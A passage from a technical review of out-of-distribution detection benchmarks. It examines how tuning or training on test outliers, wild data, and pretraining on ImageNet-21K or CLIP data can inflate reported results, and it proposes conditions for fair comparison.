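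In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier together with an image generator. The generator produces images near the edge of the ID data, and the classifier learns to assign equal probability to every class on them. A weight $\beta$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in OE. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Lee and colleagues trained and tuned a new network for each test set, using samples from that set.

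Hendrycks and colleagues reran the code with its default settings and used one network for all test sets. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and FPR95, here the share of ID images wrongly flagged, worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. The original results were more impressive, with one CIFAR-10 network detecting 39.1% of LSUN images, up from 14.0%. But the network, test sets and measure all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original gain came from tuning.

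In 2018, Kimin Lee and others published another detector, which uses Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a network. As Lee and Kang (2026) explain in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, the detector fits one weight per layer on ID images and outliers, so it has a different set of weights for each outlier dataset.

### ODIN and OpenGAN with held-out tuning

OpenOOD v1.5 uses 1,000 held-out Tiny ImageNet images for validation in both CIFAR benchmarks. For both ImageNet benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, about a tenth of that collection. The platform can search a method's settings automatically and keep the ones with the best AUROC on the validation images. Zhang and colleagues also use the validation data to choose checkpoints.

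Neither validation set is fully independent of the test data, because the rest of Tiny ImageNet is a near-OOD test set for CIFAR and the rest of OpenImage-O is a far-OOD test set for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues require that validation and test outliers share no categories. They meet this requirement within Tiny ImageNet by holding out 20 whole classes. For OpenImage-O, they describe holding out images rather than classes, so the same kind of object could appear in both the validation and test sets.

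Zhang and colleagues criticise ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and OpenGAN for using test outliers to choose settings. OpenGAN trains a generator and a discriminator on a classifier's internal features, then uses the discriminator as the detector. The table gives AUROC for these methods with the held-out validation sets.

| Benchmark | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis, several layers | OpenGAN |
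|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0% | 82.9% | 84.2% | 60.4% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 73.9% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3% | 79.9% | 58.7% | 46.3% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8% | 79.3% | 69.4% | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.3% | 80.3% | 61.9% | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.1% | 91.7% | 74.7% | 69.3% | 73.2% |

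ODIN fell behind the simple baseline it was meant to improve on in four of the six rows. In its original tests on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, it raised AUROC from 94.1% to 98.5% on resized Tiny ImageNet and from 89.0% to 89.8% on CIFAR-100. It's tempting to blame the reversal on the loss of test-set tuning, but several other things changed too:

- **The network.** Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18. In the original experiments, ODIN's gain on resized Tiny ImageNet was already only 1.1 points with a Wide ResNet, compared with 4.4 with DenseNet.
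- **The test images.** OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out the resized sets with artefacts and the Tiny ImageNet images of CIFAR classes.
- **The goal of the search.** Liang and colleagues minimised FPR95, while OpenOOD maximises AUROC.
- **The number of settings.** OpenOOD uses one choice for near and far outliers alike.

Test-set tuning probably explains little of the reversal, since ODIN kept most of its lead when Liang and colleagues tuned it on other datasets. The MSP detector is ODIN with $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. If OpenOOD's search included those values, ODIN could have lost to MSP only by choosing a setting that did at least as well on the validation images but worse on the test images. The validation images and half of the near-OOD group come from Tiny ImageNet, so either the search left out those values or settings that worked well on Tiny ImageNet worked badly on CIFAR-100.

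OpenGAN's result is close to chance on CIFAR-10 and varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 7.7 points on near-OOD and 15.5 on far-OOD. When runs differ this much, a developer who can see the test scores can improve the result a lot by picking the best run. OpenGAN would therefore score low here if it depended on that choice, but it could also score low because it works badly with this network or these features. A direct test would tune the same trained networks once on the test outliers and once on the validation set.

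### Fitting one constant or a thousand

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed OD-test, a scheme that needs three datasets: the ID data, an outlier dataset to fit the detector, and a different outlier dataset to test it.

Fitting and testing a detector on the same kind of outlier can hide its failures on other kinds. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to assign equal probability to every class when shown house numbers. AUROC on other house numbers rose from 46.6% to 99.9%, but it fell from 39.6% to 31.8% on Tiny ImageNet and from 40.7% to 34.8% on LSUN. The original network was poor, so these figures may not carry over to better ones.

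Lee and Kang measured how the risk depends on what a developer fits. They used 11 ImageNet networks and six kinds of CIFAR-100 network, all left unchanged. Each detector was a score computed from a network's features. They fitted it on half of an outlier dataset and tested it on the other half. Then they fitted it on all the other outlier datasets instead and tested it on the same images. The difference in AUROC is what the detector gained from being fitted on images from the test dataset.

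| What Lee and Kang fitted | ImageNet-1K, same dataset | ImageNet-1K, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for every feature | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

In the last row, fitting seems to add almost 14 points on CIFAR-100, but on a new kind of outlier the fitted detector scores six points lower than the unfitted one. The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. When the fitted detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, it appears to accept 26% of outliers, but it accepts 80% of those from a new dataset.

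For a linear detector, Lee and Kang derived a formula for the gap. Let $\Delta_t$ be the shift from the average ID example to the average example of outlier dataset $t$, measured relative to the spread of the data, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average shift of the other outlier datasets. The loss in separation is

$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two kinds of outlier lie three units from the ID data in perpendicular directions. The formula gives a loss of 3, the full separation, and AUROC falls from 98.3% to 50%. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

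The number of fitted parameters mattered less than the information the detector received. Lee and Kang gave one detector an image's distance to each class average, labelled by class, and another the same distances sorted by size. Only the first can learn that a certain outlier dataset lies near, say, the "bus" class. The gap between old and new outliers was 8.3 points for the first detector and 3.1 for the second on ImageNet, and 16.8 and 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

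Lee and Kang also tested the usual practice of choosing one constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset. The gap was almost zero, at −0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100, and they call the practice sound for a single constant. They acknowledge that the validation dataset was also one of the test sets, as it is in OpenOOD. The average gap is an insensitive check for leakage from this overlap. Tuning the constant separately on each test set produced gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 points, and leakage of that size on one of five or six datasets would move the average by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

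The finding is reassuring for methods like ODIN, which has two constants, but Lee and Kang did not test checkpoint selection. Two checkpoints can differ in every feature they compute, so choosing between them could favour a particular dataset more than changing one constant does.

### Artificial or real validation outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided real outliers when they chose the OE weight $\lambda$ for images. Their validation outliers were uniform noise and altered ID images:

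- averages of two images, arithmetic or geometric
- jigsaws, made by cutting an image into 16 patches and shuffling them
- images with speckle noise
- images with shifted and reordered colour channels
- images with some or all colours inverted

These images are easy to make, and tuning on them can't teach a detector to recognise the source of a real outlier dataset. They partly overlap with the 2018 test sets, though, some of which consisted of Gaussian or other random noise. The overlap probably matters little when the developer sets only one weight.

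More seriously, artificial outliers may favour settings that work badly on real ones. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that noise could be harder to detect than unfamiliar classes from the ID dataset, while house numbers were easier. Noise is therefore not simply an extreme far outlier, and a setting that handles it well may not help with photographs.

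The ODIN experiment gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost by tuning on noise instead of real images. With DenseNet, tuning on Gaussian noise worked as well as tuning on iSUN. With the Wide ResNet, it was 1.6 points worse on average, and ODIN accepted 29.7% of cropped LSUN outliers, compared with 21.8% when tuned on cropped LSUN itself. But tuning on cropped LSUN, a set of real photographs, gave worse averages than tuning on noise for both networks. Real outliers are therefore not always better for tuning, and relying on any single kind of outlier is risky.

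For tuning one or two constants, the best choice is probably several small sets of real outliers from collections that don't appear in the test. Artificial outliers are a reasonable substitute when no such collection exists. For tuning anything more flexible, the developer should leave out one whole outlier dataset at a time, as Lee and Kang did. They found that the gap shrank as they fitted the detector on more outlier datasets, and it was still shrinking when they ran out.

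### Tuning without outliers

A developer can avoid choosing outliers by tuning on ID data. *Generalized ODIN* changes the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it needs no outliers. Zhang and colleagues list the method among those tuned on test samples, which conflicts with its own paper's description, at least regarding outliers. In OpenOOD v1.5 the method scored 89.1% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, well above ODIN, but it also changes how the network is trained, so the tuning may not be the reason.

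Another approach is to retrain the classifier on some of its classes and treat the rest as validation outliers. Lee and Kang tried the strongest version they could find, from a 2026 paper by Mondal and others. On CIFAR-100, the chosen constant varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they held out, and the resulting detector did worse than one with no constant to tune.

An older result from Liang and colleagues points to the same difficulty. They trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. The best settings for those outliers were $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, which make the detector almost identical to MSP. For cropped Tiny ImageNet, the best settings for the same network were $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$. Held-out classes are useful for tuning a detector to recognise similar new classes, but they may be a poor guide to more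 distant outliers.

The remaining option is a score with nothing to tune. Lee and Kang's VarRatio takes the logarithm of an image's distance to the nearest class average and subtracts the logarithm of the variance of its distances to all the class averages. A similar score with a constant chosen on validation outliers had an AUROC only 0.3 points higher on ImageNet and 0.1 points lower on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, however, VarRatio scored 76.5%, while MSP, which also has nothing to tune, scored 78.1%.

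## When training on the test outliers' distribution is the intended setting

The rules for separating training outliers from test outliers assume that nobody knows which outliers a detector will encounter. That stops being true once the system is in use. For example, users of a plant identification app also upload photographs of pets and coffee cups, and the developer can train the next version of the detector on those photographs.

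Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, argue for using such "wild" data because it costs almost nothing to collect and often resembles future inputs more closely than an auxiliary set assembled in advance. Zhang and colleagues, however, list training on test outliers among the practices that break basic principles of machine learning and produce overoptimistic results.

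The two positions concern different claims. Suppose a detector learns from an app's uploads last month and then catches 95% of this month's outliers. This is good evidence that it will work for that app while the uploads stay much the same, but not that it would catch a kind of outlier the app has never received. The objection holds when readers mistake the first claim for the second, or when a results table ranks the detector against others that had no such uploads to learn from.

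It also matters whether the detector trained on the same images that appear in the test or on different images from the same distribution.

### Two classifiers that disagree about outliers

Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, trained on the test images themselves, without labels. Their network has one feature extractor and two classifiers, or heads, that start from different random weights. After ordinary training, the heads mostly agree on ID images but often differ on outliers. Further training on unlabelled images widens the difference, which Yu and Aizawa measure as

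$$d(x) = H(p_1(x)) - H(p_2(x)),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the heads' class probabilities and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest for a flat output. Raising $d$ pushes one head towards a flat output and the other towards certainty. This part of the loss falls to zero once the average of $d$ over the unlabelled images reaches a margin of 1.2. A classification loss on labelled ID images keeps the heads in agreement there, so most of the disagreement ends up on the outliers. The outlier score is the total absolute difference between the heads' probabilities.

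Yu and Aizawa held back 1,000 labelled images from each ID and outlier test set for tuning. They trained on the rest without labels, usually 9,000 images from each set, and then tested on the same images. AUROC was at least 99.6% in all 20 combinations of network, ID data and outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and resized Tiny ImageNet as outliers, a DenseNet reached 99.6%, compared with 90.7% for ODIN, which had not trained on the test images. Classification accuracy dropped by 5%.

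Memorisation explains little of this. Yu and Aizawa also trained on fewer images but still tested on all 18,000. The table gives the detection error (the lowest average of the two error rates at any threshold) for CIFAR-100 and cropped Tiny ImageNet.

| Unlabelled ID images | Unlabelled outliers | Detection error | Average $d$ on ID images | Average $d$ on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.7% | 0.05 | 3.08 |
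| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.05 | 2.68 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.05 | 3.93 |
| 9,000 | 500 | 3.8% | 1.08 | 3.40 |

With 1,000 images of each kind, eight-ninths of the test images were new to the network. A detector that had only memorised its training images would have had an error of about 44%.

The last two rows show that the margin depends on an unstated assumption about how common outliers are. With 100 classes, $d$ cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6. If 5% of the unlabelled images are outliers, they can raise the average by at most 0.23, so the average can reach the margin of 1.2 only if the heads also disagree about ID images. Outliers alone can meet the margin only if they make up at least 26% of the data. Most deployed systems probably receive a far smaller share.

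Yu and Aizawa also tested on a different outlier dataset from the one used in training. A network trained with cropped LSUN had an error of 0.7% on cropped Tiny ImageNet, no worse than a network trained with cropped Tiny ImageNet. The training did transfer, but this was an easy case because both outlier datasets consist of small crops from larger photographs, while CIFAR images usually show whole objects.

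### Sorting a mixed set by clustering

Near-perfect scores on Tiny ImageNet should also raise suspicion because some of its images show CIFAR-10 classes, including six breeds of dog. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted those images as ID and retested published detectors. The AUROC of Yu and Aizawa's detector fell from 99.9% to 88.9%. ODIN's fell just as far, from 99.8% to 88.8%, so training on the test images was not the cause. Relabelling probably doesn't explain the whole drop either, because a detector that separated the two datasets perfectly and guessed within Tiny ImageNet would still score 94.6%. The images may also have differed in how they were resized.

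Yang and colleagues then proposed UDG (unsupervised dual grouping), which learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID images and outliers. Before each pass through the data, it sorts all training images into 1,000 or 2,000 clusters by their features. If labelled images of one class make up more than 80% of a cluster, its unlabelled images join that class. The network learns to assign equal probability to every class for the remaining unlabelled images, as in OE.

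The unlabelled set was Tiny ImageNet's training images, and the Tiny ImageNet test images were one of six test sets. These two sets shared classes and a source but no images. The other five test sets were new to the detector, so the overlap could directly raise only one of the six scores in the average. On CIFAR-10, UDG averaged 93.8%, compared with 88.9% for OE and 83.9% for Yu and Aizawa's method trained on the same unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 79.6%, 78.5% and 74.8%, and a detector that used no outliers scored 79.3%. Yang and colleagues concluded that Yu and Aizawa's method overfits its training outliers.

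It is less clear why UDG works. Adding the cluster filter to OE cut FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 50.5% to 40.9%. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that the clustering correctly labelled less than 1% of the unlabelled ID images in each pass, which casts doubt on the explanation that the filter helped by returning ID images to their classes.

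### Both methods without the test classes

Training and test outliers share no classes in OpenOOD v1.5, so its results show how these methods perform when the assumption no longer holds. The benchmark lists Yu and Aizawa's method as MCD. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, followed by the classification accuracy.

| ID data | MSP | MCD | UDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 95.1% | 91.0% / 95.0% | 89.9% / 92.4% |
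| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.3% | 77.1% / 75.8% | 78.0% / 71.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 86.4% | 83.6% / 86.1% | 74.3% / 68.1% |

Both methods did worse than MSP on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 they still beat it by two or three points, so some of what they learned carried over to new classes.

The network and the test images also changed, so the drop from 99.6% to 77.1% does not measure leakage. The comparison also puts UDG at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues removed the CIFAR classes from their auxiliary set. UDG's filter therefore had few or no ID images to recover, and any outlier it moved into an ID class was mislabeled.

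### WOODS and the mixing rate

Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed WOODS (Wild OOD detection sans Supervision) for mixed data, and tested it on different images from those it trained on. They assume that a share $\pi$ of the wild data, the mixing rate, are outliers, and that the rest follow the same distribution as the labelled ID data. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share $a$ of ID inputs and misses a share $b$ of outliers. The share of wild inputs that it accepts is

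$$\pi b + (1-\pi)(1-a).$$

If training holds $a$ at 5%, a detector can accept fewer wild inputs only by missing fewer outliers. With $\pi$ at 10%, a detector that misses half the outliers accepts 90.5% of the wild data, and one that misses none accepts 85.5%. Training doesn't require labeling the wild data or knowing $\pi$.

WOODS therefore trains the network to accept as little wild data as possible while flagging no more than about 5% of labelled ID images and keeping its classification loss within twice that of the original classifier. A penalty grows whenever training breaks either limit. The score is the energy, $-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$. Training pushes the energy below zero on ID images and above zero on outliers.

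The formula also shows two weaknesses. First, small errors matter more when outliers are rare. With $\pi$ at 10%, an error of one percentage point in the accepted share becomes an error of ten points in $b$. Second, the constraint protects only inputs that resemble the labelled ones. If users of the plant app buy new phones, their photographs of familiar plants may look different from the labelled images, and training will favour flagging them. The experiments did not test this, because the labelled and wild ID images both came from CIFAR.

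In one experiment, Katz-Samuels and colleagues drew the wild outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers, using 70% of each outlier dataset for training and validation and the remaining 30% for testing. In another, the wild outliers were the 300,000 random images often used for OE. The table gives FPR95, here the share of outliers accepted, for CIFAR-100 with a mixing rate of 10%.

| Test outliers | Energy score, no outliers in training | WOODS, matching outliers | WOODS, random images |
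|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 79.5% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.3% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 72.1% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

WOODS improved on the energy score by 61 points with matching outliers but by only 18 with random images. Matching the outliers mattered much less on CIFAR-10, where the average was 32.9% without outliers, 3.8% with matching ones and 9.6% with random images. Training also ran longer with matching outliers (100 epochs) than with random images (50).

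The choice of baseline matters just as much. Katz-Samuels and colleagues highlight WOODS's 48.1-point lead on CIFAR-100 over a Mahalanobis detector that had no wild data. That lead would be 5.3 points if the wild outliers were random images. OE is the fairer comparison because it had the same wild data as WOODS. WOODS beat OE by 7.4 points when the wild outliers matched the test outliers and by 19.3 points when they were random images, so its advantage over OE did not depend on having seen the test distribution.

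A variant called WOODS-alt, which replaces the energy score with a small separate network, did even better with matching outliers, at 7.8%. But Katz-Samuels and colleagues expected it to do worse on new kinds of outlier, and it did in some experiments. The variant would have looked better in a test that used only matching outliers.

Whether WOODS or OE ranks higher also depends on the mixing rate. These figures are FPR95 averages over the same five test sets, with random images as the wild outliers and CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

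| Share of outliers in the wild data | OE | WOODS |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| 20% | 64.7% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 46.6% |

OE suffers when most of its "outliers" are really ID images. With a clean auxiliary set it was slightly better than WOODS.

In their main experiments, Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose settings using validation sets of known ID images and known outliers, which a team with only raw uploads would not have. Their appendix describes an alternative that needs only labelled ID data and held-out wild data. Among the settings that flag at most 5% of the ID data, it selects the one that accepts the least wild data.

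### Later work on wild data

*Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) keeps the WOODS mixing procedure but changes the OE loss. OE averages $-\log p$ over the classes, which is very large for a confident ID image because most of its class probabilities are close to zero. ID images hidden in the auxiliary set therefore have the most influence on training. The paper replaces $-\log p$ with the first few terms of a series in $(1-p)$, which stay small even when $p$ is zero. It divides the $n$th term by $n!$, whereas the Taylor series of $-\log p$ divides it by $n$.

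They trained on the random images and tested on six other datasets. On CIFAR-10 with 5% outliers in the auxiliary set, average FPR95 fell from 28.1% with OE to 11.4%. They also report beating WOODS in their own runs, but on the five test sets both papers used, their average of 12.5% matches the one in the original WOODS paper. This is a good reason both to rerun competing methods and to check the results against published figures.

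*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested WOODS on plant diseases in 2026. The wild data combined unlabelled plant photographs with the "training partition" of ImageNet-O, a set of outliers for ImageNet classifiers. The paper excludes one detector from its ranking because that detector trained on labelled outliers, but it includes WOODS. If the test outliers come from the rest of ImageNet-O, as the name "training partition" suggests, WOODS also had an advantage over methods that trained only on plants.

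### Detectors that update themselves during testing

Some detectors keep learning while in use. A typical one treats the inputs with the lowest outlier scores as ID and those with the highest as outliers, then takes a small training step on them. Yu and Aizawa's method is close to an offline version of this, since it trains on the whole test set before scoring any of it.

A detector that learns from test inputs has training and test data that share a distribution but no items, as long as it scores each input before learning from it and never revises the score. If it passes through the data again and replaces the old scores, it is tested on items it has already trained on.

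AUROC can mislead here even without leakage. It compares scores from early and late versions of the detector, which may use different scales. If all scores drift upwards and most of the outliers happen to arrive late, AUROC will be high even if the detector cannot tell outliers from inliers. Shuffling the inputs prevents this, but real uploads don't arrive shuffled. A better test is to compute AUROC within short stretches of the stream and introduce a new kind of outlier partway through. AUROC just after the switch measures how well the detector handles something new, and later values show how quickly it learns.

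### Out-of-scope queries in CLINC150

CLINC150 is a benchmark for assistant programs that sort requests into 150 intents, such as transferring money. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) also collected 1,200 queries that fit none of the intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They assigned 100 to training, 100 to validation and 1,000 to testing.

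The three sets come from the same collection process but contain different items. Larson and colleagues split the out-of-scope queries by the prompt crowd workers answered, and used at most four queries from each prompt written to elicit such queries. Workers wrote the in-scope queries in much the same way, so a model can't rely on a difference in style to tell the two kinds apart.

Training on this distribution helped much less than it did with house numbers. The language model BERT, with an extra class for out-of-scope queries, recognised 40.3% of them after training on 100 examples and 59.2% after 250. With no out-of-scope training and a threshold on its top probability, it recognised 52.3%, although the threshold was set partly using validation queries. The Rasa platform recognised the most, at 66.0%, but its accuracy on in-scope queries was 90.9%, compared with 96.7% for BERT.

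Training on outliers from the test distribution helps much less when that distribution is varied. Images of house numbers all look alike, so a detector can learn nearly everything it needs from a few hundred. Out-of-scope queries can be about almost anything, so a detector trained on a hundred of them learns little about the next thousand.

Later papers split CLINC150 in different ways. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) keeps all out-of-scope queries out of training, to follow the usual OOD setting. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 out-of-scope queries into the test set. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) re-splits its datasets into training, validation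 and test sets in the ratio 6:1:3. A new split can put one worker's similar phrasings in both training and test, which Larson and colleagues deliberately avoided. These papers all report results on CLINC150, but that alone does not make their scores comparable.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A result in this setting is useful if readers can tell what the detector had seen and what its rivals had seen. Five conditions make that possible:

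- Split each outlier source into training, validation and test parts, and keep items from the same person, prompt or recording together. If the method must train on the items it is scored on, say so and also report its score on fresh items.
- State the mixing rate and the number of outliers, and test several rates, including low ones. WOODS and OE change places between 50% and 100%.
- Rank the method only against others that had the same data. Detectors without wild data can appear in the table as a reference, to show how much the data is worth.
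- Choose settings without outlier labels if the method is supposed to work without them. Otherwise, count the labelled validation outliers as part of what it needs.
- Test on at least one outlier source that is absent from the wild data, and report that score separately.

WOODS meets all of these conditions except the one on labels. Fukuda and Aizawa state their mixing rates, give OE and WOODS the same data, and test only on unseen sources. Yu and Aizawa report results with different mixtures and with another outlier dataset, but their main table compares a detector that trained on the test images with two that did not.

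## Pretrained models and class names as hidden sources of test outliers

A detector can be exposed to test outliers even if its developer carefully filters the auxiliary set. Many detectors start from a network that someone else pretrained on a far larger collection, which can contain the test outliers. Some detectors also use a list of words, which can include the outliers' names.

Fort and colleagues' baseline for detecting CIFAR-10 images used no example outliers, but its network had first trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes labelled photographs of airplanes, frogs, trucks and many breeds of dog. The network had therefore already trained on most of the outlier classes.

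### Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K

Developers train such a network in two stages. They first train it to distinguish about 21,000 classes, with one output for each. They then replace those outputs with new ones (1,000 for an ImageNet-1K classifier) and continue training on the ID data. The network partly retains the features it learned in the first stage, and these may still distinguish an outlier class from the ID classes.

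The 980 classes in SSB-hard, an OpenOOD v1.5 test set, all come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already seen them. Zhang and colleagues don't allow auxiliary outliers to share classes with test outliers, but they don't apply this rule to pretraining data. They kept the ImageNet-1K training set unchanged so that anyone can test an already trained network on the platform. Their main results avoid the problem because they used networks trained only on ImageNet-1K.

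The exposure is greater in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), which takes every test outlier from ImageNet-21K. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes, their more general and more specific relatives in WordNet, and objects that tend to appear together, such as pool balls and pool tables. For each of 525 public classifiers, they ranked the remaining classes by the classifier's average confidence on 150 images per class. From this ranking they took groups of 1,000 classes at eleven difficulty levels (0 to 10) and tested the classifier on 50 other images of each class.

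Galil and colleagues' filter keeps ID classes out of the outliers, but it doesn't address classifiers that have already trained on the outliers. They compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and found that pretraining improved detection. At levels 0 to 3 it helped more than knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. They present this as a benefit of the training method and don't discuss the overlap between the pretraining and test classes. The gain could come from better general features, from having trained on the test classes, or from both.

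Two other results from the study suggest that exposure isn't the whole explanation. ImageNet-21K has a class for the viceroy, a butterfly that looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs, and viceroys were among the hardest outliers for most or all of them. Some of these classifiers had presumably trained on photographs labelled "viceroy", but they still made this mistake after further training on monarchs.

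In the other result, one group of vision transformers beat every other kind of network. Galil and colleagues credit training recipes that include one for pretraining on ImageNet-21K and one from a paper about training without pretraining. Other transformers trained on similar amounts of data did not do as well.

A direct test would be to pretrain one network on ImageNet-21K without the 980 SSB-hard classes and another without 980 unrelated classes, then train both on ImageNet-1K and compare their scores on SSB-hard. Ilyas and colleagues used the same control for street scenes. The test would take a lot of compute, but it would separate the effect of exposure to the SSB-hard classes from the general benefit of more data.

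Exposure to an outlier class during training can also lower a score, depending on what the network learned about the class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines benchmarks that designate one of the network's own training classes as the outlier. A detector that measures distance from the ID data correctly treats that class as familiar, and the benchmark counts this as an error. In one case the score was 0.326, well below chance, and it rose to 0.911 after retraining without the class. A check of 24 standard pairs of ID and outlier datasets flagged only one, which was hard for other reasons, so benchmarks built from two separate datasets seem free of this fault. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K is more likely to raise the score, because it teaches the network to distinguish the outlier classes from the ID classes.

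### CLIP and DINOv2 in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenAI trained CLIP on a huge number of images paired with text. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and texts together. CLIP can then classify an image without further training (zero-shot) if someone gives it the class names. With $v$ as the image's embedding and $t_k$ as the embedding of the $k$th name, the probability of class $k$ is

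$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}.$$

The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, and $\tau$ is a temperature, as in ODIN. Meta's DINOv2 learned from images without labels or text, so it needs a small classifier trained on top of its features.

In OpenOOD v1.5, the classifier normally trains only on the ID training images. A footnote exempts CLIP and DINOv2 because they were pretrained on large amounts of other data. Zhang and colleagues compared both with an ordinary ImageNet-1K classifier with the same architecture, using MSP and the highest logit as outlier scores.

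CLIP was much better on far-OOD, including in a harder test that adds corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures to the ID data. The results on near-OOD were mixed. DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier in every detection test and in classification accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues caution that it is too early to draw conclusions about CLIP, because most existing detectors don't work with it and better ones might improve its results. The current results may therefore understate what CLIP can do. They may also overstate how well it would handle something new, because the far-OOD sets contain plants, textures and varied everyday photographs, which are common on the web and so likely to resemble images in its pretraining data. DINOv2's training images included the full ImageNet collection, so its gain on near-OOD comes partly from being tested on images it had trained on, although without their labels.

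The comparison still helps someone decide whether to replace an ImageNet classifier with CLIP or DINOv2. It doesn't show that either model is better at recognising things absent from its training data, and it can't be used to rank scoring methods, since the training data changed along with the model.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outsiders can't search them for test outliers and have only indirect evidence. *COOkeD* (2025) found that CLIP tends to detect far outliers well but does very badly on near outliers when the ID images come from a domain unfamiliar to it. In one such case, a small network trained on texture photographs beat CLIP by a wide margin.

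*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces *ImageNet-FS-X* and *Wilds-FS-X*, test suites designed for models like CLIP. They include ID images taken under changed conditions, such as a different location or style. On every dataset in Wilds-FS-X, zero-shot methods did better with the changed ID images than with the original ones, although they had trained on neither. The paper attributes this to a bias in CLIP's pretraining towards certain kinds of image, but the changed images may simply have been easier. Neither study counts how many test outliers CLIP had trained on.

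Galil and colleagues found that exposure alone isn't always enough. The best version of CLIP outperformed 96% of the other models when averaged over all difficulty levels, but it fell below the median at level 10. They suggest that CLIP struggles with outliers whose descriptions resemble ID names. For example, "monarch butterfly" fits a picture of a viceroy fairly well, and if the list of class names has no better match, CLIP can't use whatever it learned about viceroys.

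### Adding the names of the outliers

Fort and colleagues supplied the missing names. In the same paper as their image examples, they gave CLIP the names of the ID classes and the test outlier classes together. The more probability an image gets from the ID names, the more likely it is to be ID. NegLabel, a detector by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, uses the same score but takes its outlier names, or negative labels, from a dictionary. For $K$ ID names and $M$ negative labels with embeddings $\tilde t_j$, the score is

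$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(v,\,\tilde t_j)/\tau}}.$$

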